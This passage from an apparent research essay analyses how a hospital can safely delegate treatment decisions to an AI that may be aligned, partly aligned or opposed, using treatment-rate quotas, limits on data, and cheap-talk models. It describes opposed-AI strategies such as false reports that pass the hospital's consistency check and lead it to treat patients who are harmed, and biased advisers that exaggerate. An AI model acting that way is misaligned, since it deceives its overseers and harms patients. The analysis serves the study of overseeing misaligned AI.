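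Now suppose the AI's preferences don't depend on the patient. As in the earlier dosing examples, half the patients need 4 mg, half need 8 mg, and the hospital's loss is the squared error, but the hospital can now give only 4, 6 or 8 mg. The AI values these doses at 1, 0 and 2. With no information, the hospital gives everyone 6 mg, the AI's least preferred dose, and loses 4 per patient.

The AI can do better with a test that identifies two thirds of the patients who need 4 mg. The hospital gives those patients 4 mg. Of the rest, three quarters need 8 mg, so the hospital is indifferent between giving them 6 mg and 8 mg. If it tosses a coin to choose, the AI gets an average of 1 from either report and has no reason to lie. The hospital's average loss falls to 2.67.

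The hospital thus learns something from an AI that doesn't care what patients need, but nothing from one that agrees with it about every patient who would benefit. As with the target slope, the outcome depends on how the AI's preferences change with the facts. Lyu and Suen prove that an adviser that ranks the actions in the same order in both states can convey information for some priors if and only if that order differs from the principal's order in each state. The AI in the dosing example meets this condition, because it ranks 6 mg last and the hospital never does.

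## Limiting inputs to an AI that may be fully aligned or fully opposed

So far, the hospital has usually needed to know how the AI's preferences change with the facts, which is hard to find out. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang ask what a hospital should do if it knows only that its AI may either share its goals or oppose them. The hospital also doesn't know what the data it gives the AI mean.

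The hospital sorts patients into groups, such as age groups, and knows the share p of each group that the treatment helps. Its payoff per patient is still 1, −1 or 0. Without the AI, it would treat everyone in groups with p above 1/2 and no one else.

The hospital has two controls. The first is which extra data to give the AI, such as scans or clinical notes. The hospital doesn't know which scans point to success, but it knows that each patient's chance of success, given the data, lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound H. If the bounds are 0 and 1, the data might predict every outcome with certainty. If both equal p, the data add no information. The second control is a treatment rate r, the share of each group that the AI must treat. The hospital can check this rate by counting treatments, even if it can't check the AI's reasoning about a patient. US regulators already use group-level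 selection rates in hiring and approval rates in lending as warning signs.

The AI then chooses which patients to treat. It knows exactly how the data relate to success, and it tries to either maximise or minimise the hospital's payoff.

In ordinary information design, the hospital picks a signal and knows what each result means. Here it picks only a range of possible meanings. Fudenberg and Liang call this "ambiguity-set design" in the April 2026 version of their paper.

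### Judging a design by its best and worst case

Each design, consisting of bounds and treatment rates, has a best-case payoff, with an aligned AI and the most favourable facts that the bounds allow, and a worst-case payoff, with an opposed AI and the least favourable facts. The *risk-reward frontier* is the set of payoff pairs that no other design improves on. As mentioned earlier, the hospital chooses among them by maximising

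η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff),

where a higher η means more caution.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this rule in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he meant it for situations with too little evidence to assign probabilities to the possibilities. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977), Arrow and Hurwicz set out to describe complete ignorance, in which no prior information singles out any possibility.

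The rule of ignoring everything between the extremes follows from conditions that look harmless. Suppose that it doesn't matter which possibility has which payoff, and that merging two possibilities makes no difference if each option being compared pays the same in both. An option that pays 0, 0 and 1 in three possibilities is then exactly as good as one that pays 0, 1 and 1, since each reduces to one possibility that pays 0 and one that pays 1. An option that pays 0, 0.5 and 1 is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so all three are equally good and only the best and worst payoffs matter.

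The frontier doesn't depend on η. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) studies a decision maker who ranks one option above another only if it does better in both the best and the worst case. This leaves many pairs unranked. The paper shows that, under some further conditions, the only way to complete the ranking is with a weighted average of the two cases, using a single fixed weight.

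*Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) uses the same criterion to decide whom to treat. The effect of treatment on each type of patient lies within given bounds, and a planner who weights the extremes equally treats the patients for whom the midpoint is positive. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, by contrast, the hospital can choose the bounds.

### Why limits on treatment rates aren't enough

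Suppose first that the hospital doesn't restrict the data, so that L = 0 and H = 1, and controls only the treatment rate.

In a group with p of at most 1/2, the hospital gets 0 if it treats nobody. If it tells the AI to treat a share r of the group, where r is at most p, the hospital gets r from an aligned AI, which treats only patients who benefit, and −r from an opposed AI, which treats only patients who are harmed. Rates above p don't help, because an aligned AI would run out of patients who benefit.

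In a group with p above 1/2, the hospital would get 2p − 1 by treating everyone. If it tells the AI to leave out a share k of the group (at most 1 − p), an aligned AI adds k to the payoff by leaving out only patients who would be harmed, while an opposed AI subtracts k by leaving out only patients who would benefit.

In both kinds of group, each unit of best-case gain therefore comes with one unit of worst-case loss, so the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1. It runs from the *distrust point*, where the hospital ignores the AI, to the *reliance point*, where the hospital sets r = p. The slope is the same in every group, so adding up the groups doesn't change it.

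Moving k units along the line changes the hospital's weighted payoff by

(1 − η)k − ηk = (1 − 2η)k.

In every group, the hospital should exclude the AI if η is above 1/2 and go all the way to the reliance point if η is below 1/2. The treatment rate affects how much the hospital risks on the AI, but it doesn't change the cutoff.

Fixing the treatment rate still protects the hospital against an AI that treats too many people. In the original example, where treatment helps 40 percent of patients, an opposed AI with full data causes a loss of 0.6 per patient. With the rate fixed at 40 percent, the loss is at most 0.4.

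### Limiting what the data can show

To improve the odds, the hospital has to restrict the data. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, a group has a success rate of 4/9 and the hospital has η = 5/8. We restate it for 180 patients, of whom treatment would help 80 and harm 100.

With unrestricted data and a treatment rate of 4/9, an aligned AI treats the 80 patients who benefit, and an opposed AI treats 80 of the 100 who don't. The hospital gets either 4/9 or −4/9 per patient. Its weighted payoff is

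5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9,

so it would be better off treating nobody.

Now suppose that the hospital provides data with bounds of 1/3 and 1, and sets the treatment rate at 1/6, or 30 patients. The data can identify at most 30 certain successes, because the other 150 patients must still have an average chance of at least 1/3, which accounts for 50 of the 80 successes. An aligned AI treats the 30 certain successes, for a total of 30. An opposed AI treats 30 of the others, of whom 10 benefit and 20 are harmed, for a total of −10. The hospital gets 1/6 per patient in the best case and −1/18 in the worst, and its weighted payoff is

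5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36.

The hospital now gets three units of possible gain for each unit of possible loss. It needs more than 5/3 units when η = 5/8, and it got only one with unrestricted data.

The table shows totals for other lower bounds, all with an upper bound of 1. In each row, the number of patients the AI treats equals the number that the data could identify as certain successes.

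| Lower bound L | Patients treated | Best-case total | Worst-case total | Weighted total at η = 5/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | −80 | −20 |
| 1/5 | 55 | 55 | −33 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 | −10 | 5 |
| 2/5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | −2.7 | 3.3 |
| 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher lower bound improves the odds but leaves fewer patients for the AI to help. For p below 1/2, the weighted payoff per patient is

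(p − L)/(1 − L) − 2η(p − L).

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best lower bound,

L = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)).

With p = 4/9 and η = 5/8, the square root is 2/3 and L is 1/3. The hospital should leave the data unrestricted if the formula gives a negative number, and exclude the AI if it gives p or more.

### Why the limit is on one side

Lowering the upper bound only does harm here. If H were 0.8 instead of 1, with L still at 1/3, the AI would have to treat about 43 patients to make full use of the data. The best-case total would fall from 30 to about 26, and the worst-case from −10 to about −14.

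This is because the hospital treats nobody in this group by default. If the data identify a patient who would certainly benefit from treatment, an aligned AI can treat them, while an opposed AI can only leave them untreated, as the hospital would have done. But if the data identify a patient whom treatment would certainly harm, an opposed AI can hurt them by treating them. An aligned AI has less use for that information, because the patient would have gone untreated anyway.

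When treatment usually helps, the default is to treat everyone. The principal should therefore limit how clearly the data identifies patients whom treatment would probably help, but not how clearly it identifies patients whom treatment would harm, because an aligned AI can use that information to spare them.

Suppose treatment would help 210 of 300 patients and harm the other 90, so p = 0.7. Treating everybody gives a total of 210 − 90 = 120. The hospital could give the AI data with bounds of 0 and 0.75 and tell it to leave out 20 patients. An aligned AI leaves out 20 people who would certainly be harmed, and the total rises to 140. An opposed AI leaves out 20 people with a 0.75 chance of success, so 15 miss out on a benefit, 5 avoid harm, and the total falls to 110. The possible gain of 20 is therefore twice the possible loss of 10. The best upper bound is √(p/(2η)), which is about 0.75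 at η = 5/8.

Xu's best algorithm was also strong on only one side, but which side depended on whether the doctor was too cautious or too eager. When an AI might be fully aligned or fully opposed, the side depends on what the hospital would do without it.

A hospital that can choose the bounds faces a curved frontier instead of a straight line. For a group with p below 1/2, we can eliminate L and write the worst-case loss as a function of the best-case gain r:

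loss = r(1 − 2p + r)/(1 − r).

With p = 4/9, the first small gain adds only a ninth as much risk. Once r reaches 4/9, each further unit of gain would add 2.6 units of risk. The frontier curves because the hospital loosens its limits on the data as it accepts more risk, even though the AI is either fully aligned or fully opposed.

### Which groups to delegate first

With an upper bound of 1, the hospital gets 1/(1 − 2L) units of possible gain per unit of possible loss. L can't exceed p, so in a group with p below 1/2, the best odds the hospital can approach are 1/(1 − 2p) to 1. In a group with p above 1/2, they are 1/(2p − 1) to 1. The odds are therefore best in groups whose success rate is close to 1/2.

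A hospital needs odds better than η/(1 − η) to 1, so it should delegate a group only if

η < 1/(1 + |2p − 1|).

As η falls, the hospital first delegates the groups closest to 1/2, then those further away. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups, for which their formulas give the following cutoffs.

| Age group | Success rate p | Without the AI | Best odds | Delegate if η is below | Leave data unrestricted if η is at or below |
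| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 9 to 1 | 9/10 | 5/18 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everybody | 2.5 to 1 | 5/7 | 7/20 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 1.25 to 1 | 5/9 | 9/20 |

A hospital with η = 5/8 should delegate the first two groups and treat nobody over 75.

The last column runs in the opposite order. The youngest group is the first one the hospital should delegate, but the last one for which it should lift all limits on the data. In the oldest group, the lower bound can't rise above 0.1, so limiting the data barely improves the odds, and the hospital is soon better off without a limit.

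The cutoffs can make delegation look more attractive than it is. A hospital that puts 80 percent of the weight on the worst case should still delegate the youngest group to the AI, but only about 6 percent of those patients would get treatment, and the weighted payoff would be about 0.003 per patient. The cost of running the AI could easily outweigh that.

If the hospital has to take the bounds as given, the order can be different. Each group then has its own fixed odds, and the hospital should start with the group with the best odds. The overall frontier is made of straight segments and bends wherever the hospital adds a group.

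### Three variations

Fudenberg and Liang first consider a hospital that also controls how common each value in the data is. For example, it might choose a data field that flags exactly 30 of the 180 patients. This doesn't improve the frontier, because the hospital still doesn't know whether the flag marks the 30 patients most likely to benefit or 30 of those least likely to.

The second variation drops the fixed treatment rate. The AI instead reports how the data relate to success, and the hospital treats every patient whose reported chance of success is at least 1/2. The hospital can check only whether the report matches the group's known success rate.

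In the September 2025 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang show how an opposed AI could abuse this. Suppose treatment would help 40 of 100 patients, and a data field identifies exactly those 40. The AI reports that none of the 40 would benefit and that two thirds of the other 60 would. The report implies 40 successes overall, so it passes the check. The hospital then treats the other 60, all of whom are harmed, and loses 0.6 per patient.

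The hospital could defend itself by choosing a field that singles out fewer than 20 of the 100 patients. To get the rest treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of more than 80 patients would benefit, which is more successes than the group has. But this also limits an aligned AI to helping fewer than 20 patients. The hospital can always do at least as well by fixing the treatment rate as by relying on reports, because a fixed rate lets an opposed AI choose which patients to treat but not how many.

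The third variation lets gains and losses differ in size. If a success gains 3 and a failure loses 1, the hospital should treat when the chance of success is at least t = 1/4. The distance between a group's chance p and this threshold is now divided by how far p could move. This gives (t − p)/(1 − p) for groups with p below both t and 1/2, and (p − t)/p for groups with p above both. The result is about 0.17 for patients over 75 and 0.64 for those aged 40 to 75, so the hospital should now delegate the oldest group before the middle one. The youngest group falls between 1/4 and 1/2, a range for which Fudenberg and Liang do not work out the best bounds.

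### Can a hospital know the bounds?

The assumption I find hardest to accept is that the hospital can put bounds on data it doesn't understand. Fudenberg and Liang assume that it can get any bounds it wants by choosing among existing kinds of data or constructing new ones. In the September version, they suggest that a hospital might expect social media data to provide little information about the need for treatment. It might also believe that some patterns of irregular heartbeat could strongly support a procedure but none could rule it out.

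These beliefs could be right, but they concern what a system better than the hospital at finding patterns could learn from the data. Fudenberg and Liang motivate the model by noting that AIs can draw inferences their users can't verify. The bounds also have to cover everything the AI knows about a patient, including anything it learns from other sources.

A mistake about the bounds can be harmful. Suppose the hospital in the 180-patient example believes the lower bound is 1/3 when the data reveal everything. An opposed AI could then fill its quota with 30 patients who would all be harmed, and the hospital's weighted total would be −7.5 instead of 5. The hospital would have done better to shut the AI out if the true lower bound is below 1/5. The treatment rate still limits the loss to 30, because the rate doesn't depend on what the data mean.

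Adding noise would guarantee some bounds without any knowledge of the data. Suppose that the hospital replaces a random share d of records with records drawn at random from the same group, and the AI can't tell which ones. Whatever the original data could show, each patient's chance of success now lies between

dp and 1 − d(1 − p).

Unfortunately, these are the wrong kind of bounds. With p = 4/9 and half of the records replaced, they are 2/9 and 13/18. An aligned AI that treats 80 of the 180 patients then gains the hospital about 36, and an opposed AI loses it about 44. The odds are 0.8 to 1, worse than without noise. This kind of noise worsens the odds in any group whose success rate isn't exactly 1/2, because it pulls every estimate towards the group's average, where the default action is already right.

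To limit only the evidence of harm, the hospital needs some idea of which data indicate harm. It could learn this from past outcomes, but the more it learns, the less it needs the AI to interpret the data. The advice is therefore most useful to a hospital that understands a kind of test in general but lacks the skill to read individual results. It might know, for example, that a positive result can be conclusive and a negative one can't. Fudenberg and Liang leave it to future work to derive realistic bounds from the statistical properties of the data.

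The formulas also depend on the AI having perfect knowledge. Fudenberg and Liang assume complete accuracy to isolate the problem of a capable AI with bad goals, while *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats an AI's accuracy and its values as separate reasons for or against delegating. Random mistakes by the AI have the same effect as noisy records. They reduce both the good an aligned AI does and the harm an opposed AI does, but they reduce the good proportionally more, so the hospital should delegate less to an AI that makes them than the formulas suggest.

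### What the two extremes leave out

The model assumes that the data relate to success in whatever way best serves the AI's goal. In the 180-patient example, this means assuming that the data are as revealing as the bounds allow, whether the AI is fully aligned or fully opposed. In the September version, Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading η as the probability that the AI is misaligned, but that reading assumes the data are revealing. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a broader reading, in which the weight is the decision maker's subjective probability that the uncertainty will resolve unfavourably.

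The fixed treatment rate requires the AI to treat 30 of the 180 patients even if the data turn out to be useless. In that case, the hospital loses about 3.3 on average, even if the AI is aligned. The hospital can avoid this loss by making the rate a maximum instead of a quota, so that an aligned AI with useless data can treat nobody. An opposed AI would do the same damage as before, because with bounds of 1/3 and 1 it can always find 30 patients whose treatment doesn't help the hospital on average.

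A maximum is therefore never worse than a quota in this example and is sometimes better. But the two have the same best and worst cases, so Hurwicz's rule rates them equally. More generally, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that the conditions behind the rule contradict the requirement that an option be preferred whenever it is never worse than another and sometimes better. The hospital should use the rule only to narrow its choices, and then prefer a maximum where treatment usually fails and a minimum where it usually helps.

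Suppose the hospital decides that its AI might be partially aligned, as well as fully aligned or fully opposed. For any given design, the payoff with a partially aligned AI can't be above the best case or below the worst, so this possibility changes neither the frontier nor the advice. Partial alignment can make a difference only if the hospital is willing to rule out full opposition.

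## What intermediate alignment does to the trade-off between gain and risk

If the hospital can rule out full opposition from the AI, its worst case can improve. How much it improves depends on what the AI maximises besides the hospital's payoff. Fudenberg and Liang leave open whether their straight frontier would curve if the AI maximised λu + (1 − λ)w.

Their definitions are precise enough to work out the answer for particular choices of w, which we do in the next four subsections. We use the same group of 180 patients, of whom treatment would help 80, so p = 4/9. The hospital fixes the number of patients the AI treats and, unless we say otherwise, doesn't limit the data. The best and worst cases still combine the AI's goals with the most and least favourable facts. With an AI that might be fully opposed, the hospital gets one unit of possible gain for each unit of possible loss.

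### If the other goal is the opposite of the hospital's

When w = −u, the AI maximises (2λ − 1)u, so it acts as if it were fully aligned whenever λ is above 1/2. If the hospital knows that λ is above 1/2, the only remaining risk is that the data don't show well enough who would benefit. In the worst case, the data are useless and the AI has to fill its quota, a share r of the group, at random. The hospital then gets r(2p − 1), which is −r/9. In the best case, the AI treats only patients who benefit, and the hospital gets r.

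At r = 4/9, the worst case is −4/81 and the best case is 4/9. In totals, the hospital risks losing about 9 for a chance to gain 80. Both amounts grow in proportion to r, so the frontier is still a straight line from (0, 0), but its slope is −9 instead of −1.

Limiting the data here would only lower the best case. It can't improve the worst case, because the data may be useless anyway. As before, a better safeguard is to make the quota a maximum, so that the hospital could gain 80 and would risk nothing.

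If the hospital knows that λ is below 1/2, the AI is in effect fully opposed to it. Even with the most favourable facts, which now means useless data, the hospital loses r/9, so it should treat nobody. The frontier is the single point (0, 0).

If λ could be on either side of 1/2, the hospital faces the original frontier, as if the AI were either fully aligned or fully opposed, and the original advice about limiting data applies. For example, knowing that λ is between 0.45 and 0.95 helps the hospital no more than knowing nothing about λ.

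### If the other goal is revenue

Now suppose w is 1 for every patient treated. A fixed quota also fixes the revenue, so the AI can't increase it by choosing different patients. Any AI with λ above 0 therefore uses the data to pick the patients most likely to benefit, and the slope is −9 again, even at λ = 0.01. The same is true of an AI that wants to save money.

A maximum is less effective against an AI that likes revenue, because the AI treats anyone whose chance of success is at least 1 − 1/(2λ). If λ is 0.9 or less, that threshold is at most 4/9, so the AI treats as many patients as allowed even when the data are useless. If λ is higher, the least favourable data put patients exactly at the threshold, and the hospital loses r(1/λ − 1). At λ = 0.95, that is one unit of possible loss for every 19 units of possible gain. The frontier is still straight, but it gets steeper as λ approaches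 1.

A fixed treatment rate thus protects the hospital against goals that concern only how many patients the AI treats, but not against goals that concern which ones.

### If the AI prefers certain patients

Suppose the AI favours patients with some trait unrelated to need, such as generous insurance. Need is now a continuous scale of how much a patient would benefit. Need and the trait are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The AI scores each patient as λ times need plus (1 − λ) times the trait, and fills its quota with the highest-scoring patients.

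The correlation between this score and need is

λ/√(λ² + (1 − λ)²).

With normal distributions, this correlation is also the share of the full *targeting gain* that the AI achieves, whatever the quota. The targeting gain is the improvement over treating the same number of patients at random. For example, the tenth of patients with the greatest need have an average need of 1.75. If an AI with λ = 0.5 chooses which tenth to treat, the average need of those patients is 1.24, or 71 percent of 1.75.

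The table shows how this share changes if the hospital removes some of the data. "Half the need data" means the remaining data explain half of the variation in need, and similarly for the trait.

| λ | All data | Half the need data | Half the trait data | No trait data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 97% | 67% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 41% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 12% | 33% | 100% |

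An unrelated goal wastes some of the gain, but it doesn't make the AI seek out patients whom treatment would harm. Even at λ = 0, its choices are no worse than random. Limiting data about need is therefore the wrong precaution. It makes the AI less able to help and gives the trait more influence over the ranking. At λ = 0.5, halving the need data cuts the share from 71 to 41 percent, whereas a fully aligned AI would still achieve 71 percent with the halved data.

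Removing data about the trait works much better, but the hospital has to know what the trait is and make sure the AI can't infer it from other data. An AI that can't see insurance records may still be able to guess a patient's insurance from their address and employer.

### If the trait might be related to need

The hospital may not know that the trait is unrelated to need. To see what this does to the frontier, we return to treatment that either works or fails and let w be 1 for each treated patient with the trait. The AI will pass over one patient for another who has the trait as long as the second patient's chance of success is lower by no more than

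d = (1 − λ)/(2λ).

At λ = 0.8, d is 1/8. In the best case, the data reveal every outcome and the AI treats the 80 patients who benefit. In the worst case, 80 patients have the trait, and treatment has a 3/8 chance of success for them and a 1/2 chance for the other 100. The AI is just willing to treat the 80 with the trait, of whom 30 benefit and 50 are harmed, so the hospital loses 20. The hospital's odds are therefore 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.

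For smaller quotas, the possible loss per patient in the group is

r(1 − 2p) + 2d·r(1 − r),

as long as (1 − r)d is no more than p. The first term is the loss from useless data. The second comes from the AI's preference for the trait, and it makes the relationship curved. Unfortunately, it curves the wrong way. With a quota of 40, the hospital can gain 40 or lose 12.2, so its odds are only 3.3 to 1.

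The hospital would do better to toss a coin between treating nobody and setting a quota of 80, for an average gain of 40 or an average loss of 10. Fudenberg and Liang's definition of the frontier allows this kind of randomisation, so under it the frontier is still a straight line if the hospital varies only the treatment rate.

| λ | Sacrifice d in the chance of success | Possible loss with a quota of 80 | Odds |
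| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 8.9 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 13.8 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 31.1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53.3 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5/13 (about 0.38) or less | 0.8 or more | 80 | 1 to 1 |

These losses are upper limits for any other goal that values treating each patient at between 0 and 1, because the calculation allows any relationship between the trait and need. The hospital therefore needs to know only the other goal's range and the lowest plausible λ. If λ is 5/13 or less, a partially aligned AI can do as much damage as a fully opposed one.

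The lowest plausible λ also matters when choosing how to train the AI. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, some training methods make the AI less biased on average but leave the designer less certain about the bias that remains. In our example, suppose one method reliably produces λ = 0.8, and another usually produces 0.9 but occasionally 0.5. With a quota of 80, the possible gain is the same, but the possible loss is 20 with the first method and 53 with the second. A hospital that looks only at the best and worst cases should choose the first.

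With an AI that might be fully opposed, a hospital with η = 5/8 should set a lower bound of 1/3 on what the data can show and treat 30 patients, for a weighted total of 5. If it knows that λ is at least 0.8, it should drop the limit and set the quota at 80, for a weighted total of

3/8 × 80 − 5/8 × 20 = 17.5.

At λ = 0.8, limiting the need data is worthwhile only if η is above about 0.79. With an AI that might be fully opposed, the cutoff is 5/18, or about 0.28.

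If the hospital can limit the need data as well as the treatment rate, the frontier at λ = 0.8 is curved for possible gains up to about 11 and straight from there to 80. So in this example, ruling out strong misalignment removes most of the curve.

Removing the trait data is again better than limiting the need data, provided that the AI can't infer the trait. The AI then ranks patients by need alone, so the odds with a quota of 80 rise from 4:1 to 9:1, and the weighted total rises to about 24. But a trait such as age may help predict need, in which case removing it gives up some of the possible gain.

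### Separating the AI's goals from the facts

So far the worst case has always combined the AI's goals with the least favourable facts. Fudenberg and Liang list separating the two as another open question, and an appendix to the September 2025 version of their paper works out one case. In that version, the hospital acts on the AI's reports instead of fixing a treatment rate. The appendix assumes that treatment would help fewer than a third of patients and that the facts are unfavourable with probability β.

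Suppose treatment would help 30 of 100 patients and the hospital gives the AI a data field that singles out 30 of them. The hospital's totals are:

| | Unfavourable facts | Favourable facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed AI | −30 | 0 |
| Aligned AI | 0 | 30 |

If the facts are unfavourable, the field is useless. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital treats nobody. If the facts are favourable, the field picks out exactly the patients who would benefit. An opposed AI can't get the other 70 treated, because a report that led the hospital to treat them would fail its check against the known success rate. The most harm the AI can do is to report that the field is useless.

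An opposed AI therefore gives the hospital −30β on average, and an aligned AI gives it 30(1 − β). The frontier is again a straight line, with a slope of −(1 − β)/β. If β is 0.2, the hospital gains 4 times as much from an aligned AI as it loses from an opposed one. A hospital that puts a weight of η on the AI being opposed should use the AI if η + β is less than 1.

This calculation also weakens the case for a fixed treatment rate. When the AI's goals and the facts are always both good or both bad, a fixed rate is at least as good for the hospital as relying on reports. But here, fixing the rate at 30 patients changes each 0 in the table to −12, because the AI has to treat 30 patients even if the data are useless. At β = 1/2, a fixed rate gives the hospital either 9 or −21, while reports give it either 15 or −15.

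We can't simply add a partially aligned AI to this model. The proofs rely on the hospital never needing a data field with more than two values, and Fudenberg and Liang note that their argument for this fails if there is a third, partially aligned type of AI.

### Learning from repeated decisions

Fudenberg and Liang also leave open what happens if the hospital uses the AI repeatedly and observes the results. The hospital would then learn about the AI's alignment by delegating early, but it would risk early harm.

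As in the dosing example, one patient could be enough to tell whether the AI is fully aligned or fully opposed, if the data reveal every outcome and the AI doesn't behave well during the trial and then stop.

Partial misalignment is harder to detect, even if the AI doesn't try to hide it. In the worst case for λ = 0.8, treatment works for 3/8 of the patients the AI chooses, compared with 4/9 if it chose at random. A standard statistical test would need about 400 treated patients to detect that difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level.

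Fudenberg and Liang hope to derive realistic bounds on the data from statistical properties, including the number of values a field can take. That number won't be enough on its own, because they prove that a field with two values can produce the same frontier as one with many.

### Choosing a signal for an AI whose payoff is unknown

Other economists have studied similar uncertainty in ordinary information design, where the principal knows what each signal means. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a sender who has a best guess about the situation, called the conjecture, but worries that it may be wrong. The sender first finds all the signals with the highest guaranteed payoff, then uses the conjecture to choose among them. The worst case takes absolute priority, whereas Hurwicz's rule weighs it against the best case.

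The sender in this model is unsure what else the receiver might learn and which strategy the receiver will choose. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts them all. If a witness then proves that one of the guilty defendants is guilty, only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, which is just under half, so the judge convicts one person instead of 60. An investigation that fully reveals who is guilty yields 30 convictions whatever the witness says.

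Dworczak and Pavan compare the payoff from pooling two states with the payoff from full disclosure to decide whether the sender must separate them. Pooling is unsafe if its payoff is lower at even one belief that outside information could produce. By this test, the prosecutor should reveal everything.

The same problem arises in the example with three groups of patients. Suppose each group has 100 patients and λ is 2/3, so that the AI's threshold is 0.75. If the hospital pools the upper two groups, the AI treats all 200 patients and the hospital gains 100. But if the AI learns from another source that one of them belongs to the top group, the average chance for the other 199 falls just below 0.75, so the AI treats only that patient and the hospital gains 0.8. Revealing the groups guarantees a gain of 80, as long as the other source has information only about which group each patient is in.

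Uncertainty about λ doesn't require such a drastic response. When the hospital wasn't sure whether the AI's threshold was 0.75 or 0.85, it could still pool a fifth of the middle group and do better than with full disclosure. Dworczak and Pavan's advice is therefore more relevant when the AI can search for information than when its goals are uncertain.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) deals with unknown goals. The sender wants the receiver to say yes but doesn't know the receiver's payoff. *Regret* is the difference between what the sender could have achieved if it had known that payoff and what it does achieve. If the sender knows nothing about the payoff, no signal performs well in every case. If it knows only how the receiver ranks the states by how good it is to say yes in them, it can keep its regret to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are.

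We can derive the same number for the courtroom. Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's threshold t. If he did, he could get a conviction rate of 0.3/t, or 1 if t is below 0.3. Let F(t) be the share of defendants whose probability of guilt is at least t after the investigation. To keep his regret to R or less, he needs

F(t) ≥ min(1, 0.3/t) − R for every t.

The area under F is the average probability of guilt, which must be 0.3. If R is at least 0.3, the area under the right-hand side, where it is positive, is 0.3 × ln(1/R). This is at most 0.3 only if R is at least 1/e. A smaller R would need more area, so 1/e is the lowest R he can achieve.

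The investigation that achieves this clears 37 of every 100 defendants outright and spreads the rest over probabilities of guilt from 0.3 to 0.82. The prosecutor is never more than 37 convictions short of what he could have achieved. He could be 70 short with a fully revealing investigation, and nearly 60 short with the one designed for a threshold of 0.5. But if the judge's threshold turns out to be 0.5, she convicts only 23 defendants, compared with 30 under full disclosure.

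The guarantee limits the absolute size of the sender's shortfall, but *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* shows that no signal guarantees the sender a fixed fraction of what it could have achieved. In the courtroom example, the best guaranteed fraction is 45 percent when 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and it falls towards zero as guilty defendants become rarer.

*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) finds similar hedging when the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior, which affects the decision in much the same way as an unknown threshold. The best signal leads the receiver to approve in more states than usual, but with a lower probability. Both parties can be worse off when the sender is more uncertain.

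The regret guarantee applies only partly to a hospital that doesn't know λ. An AI that also cares about revenue or saving money meets the condition on rankings, because a higher chance of success always makes it more willing to treat. A fully opposed AI fails the condition, as does one that favours a trait found mostly in patients who don't benefit, if λ is low enough. The guarantee also assumes a sender who always wants a yes, whereas the hospital wants the AI to refuse to treat patients whom treatment would probably harm.

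## When the AI advises and the principal decides

If the hospital makes the decision itself and uses the AI only for advice, the hard part is judging how much of the advice to believe. That depends on whether the AI has a known bias, may be hostile, or competes with other advisers.

### Advice that nobody can check

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser sees the state and sends a message, and the other party then acts. Nobody can verify the message, and sending it doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff. Economists call this *cheap talk*. Suppose a patient needs a dose ω that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Losses are squared errors, as before, and the AI again wants a dose that is higher than ω by b.

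If the hospital believed exact reports, the AI would report ω + b. If the hospital then subtracted b, the AI would add 2b, and so on. Vague reports avoid this problem. With b = 0.1, the AI can report "low" when the patient needs less than 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The hospital responds with the average need in each range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a patient who needs 0.2, the AI would prefer a dose of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. For a patient who needs exactly 0.3, it would prefer 0.4, which is halfway between the two doses.

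The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest range has length ℓ, N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, the hospital can distinguish at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Bias b | Messages | Boundaries between ranges | Hospital's loss with advice | Hospital's loss if the AI sets the dose |
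| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

With a single message the hospital learns nothing, and 0.083 is also its loss with no adviser at all.

These are the most informative outcomes. Less informative ones are also stable, including one in which the hospital ignores every message, so the AI has no reason to send useful ones. Crawford and Sobel show that if the parties coordinate on the most informative outcome, the party who acts does better as their preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected the proof that outcomes of this kind exist, but the theorem was right.

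When the hospital committed to a signal and the AI acted on it, a constant bias had no effect on the best signal. The bias matters here because the AI reports after seeing the patient and can't commit to being honest. This inability also hurts the AI. Its average loss is the hospital's loss plus b², so with b = 0.1 it loses 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to exact reports. Without commitment, it would gain by exaggerating whenever the hospital believed its reports were exact.

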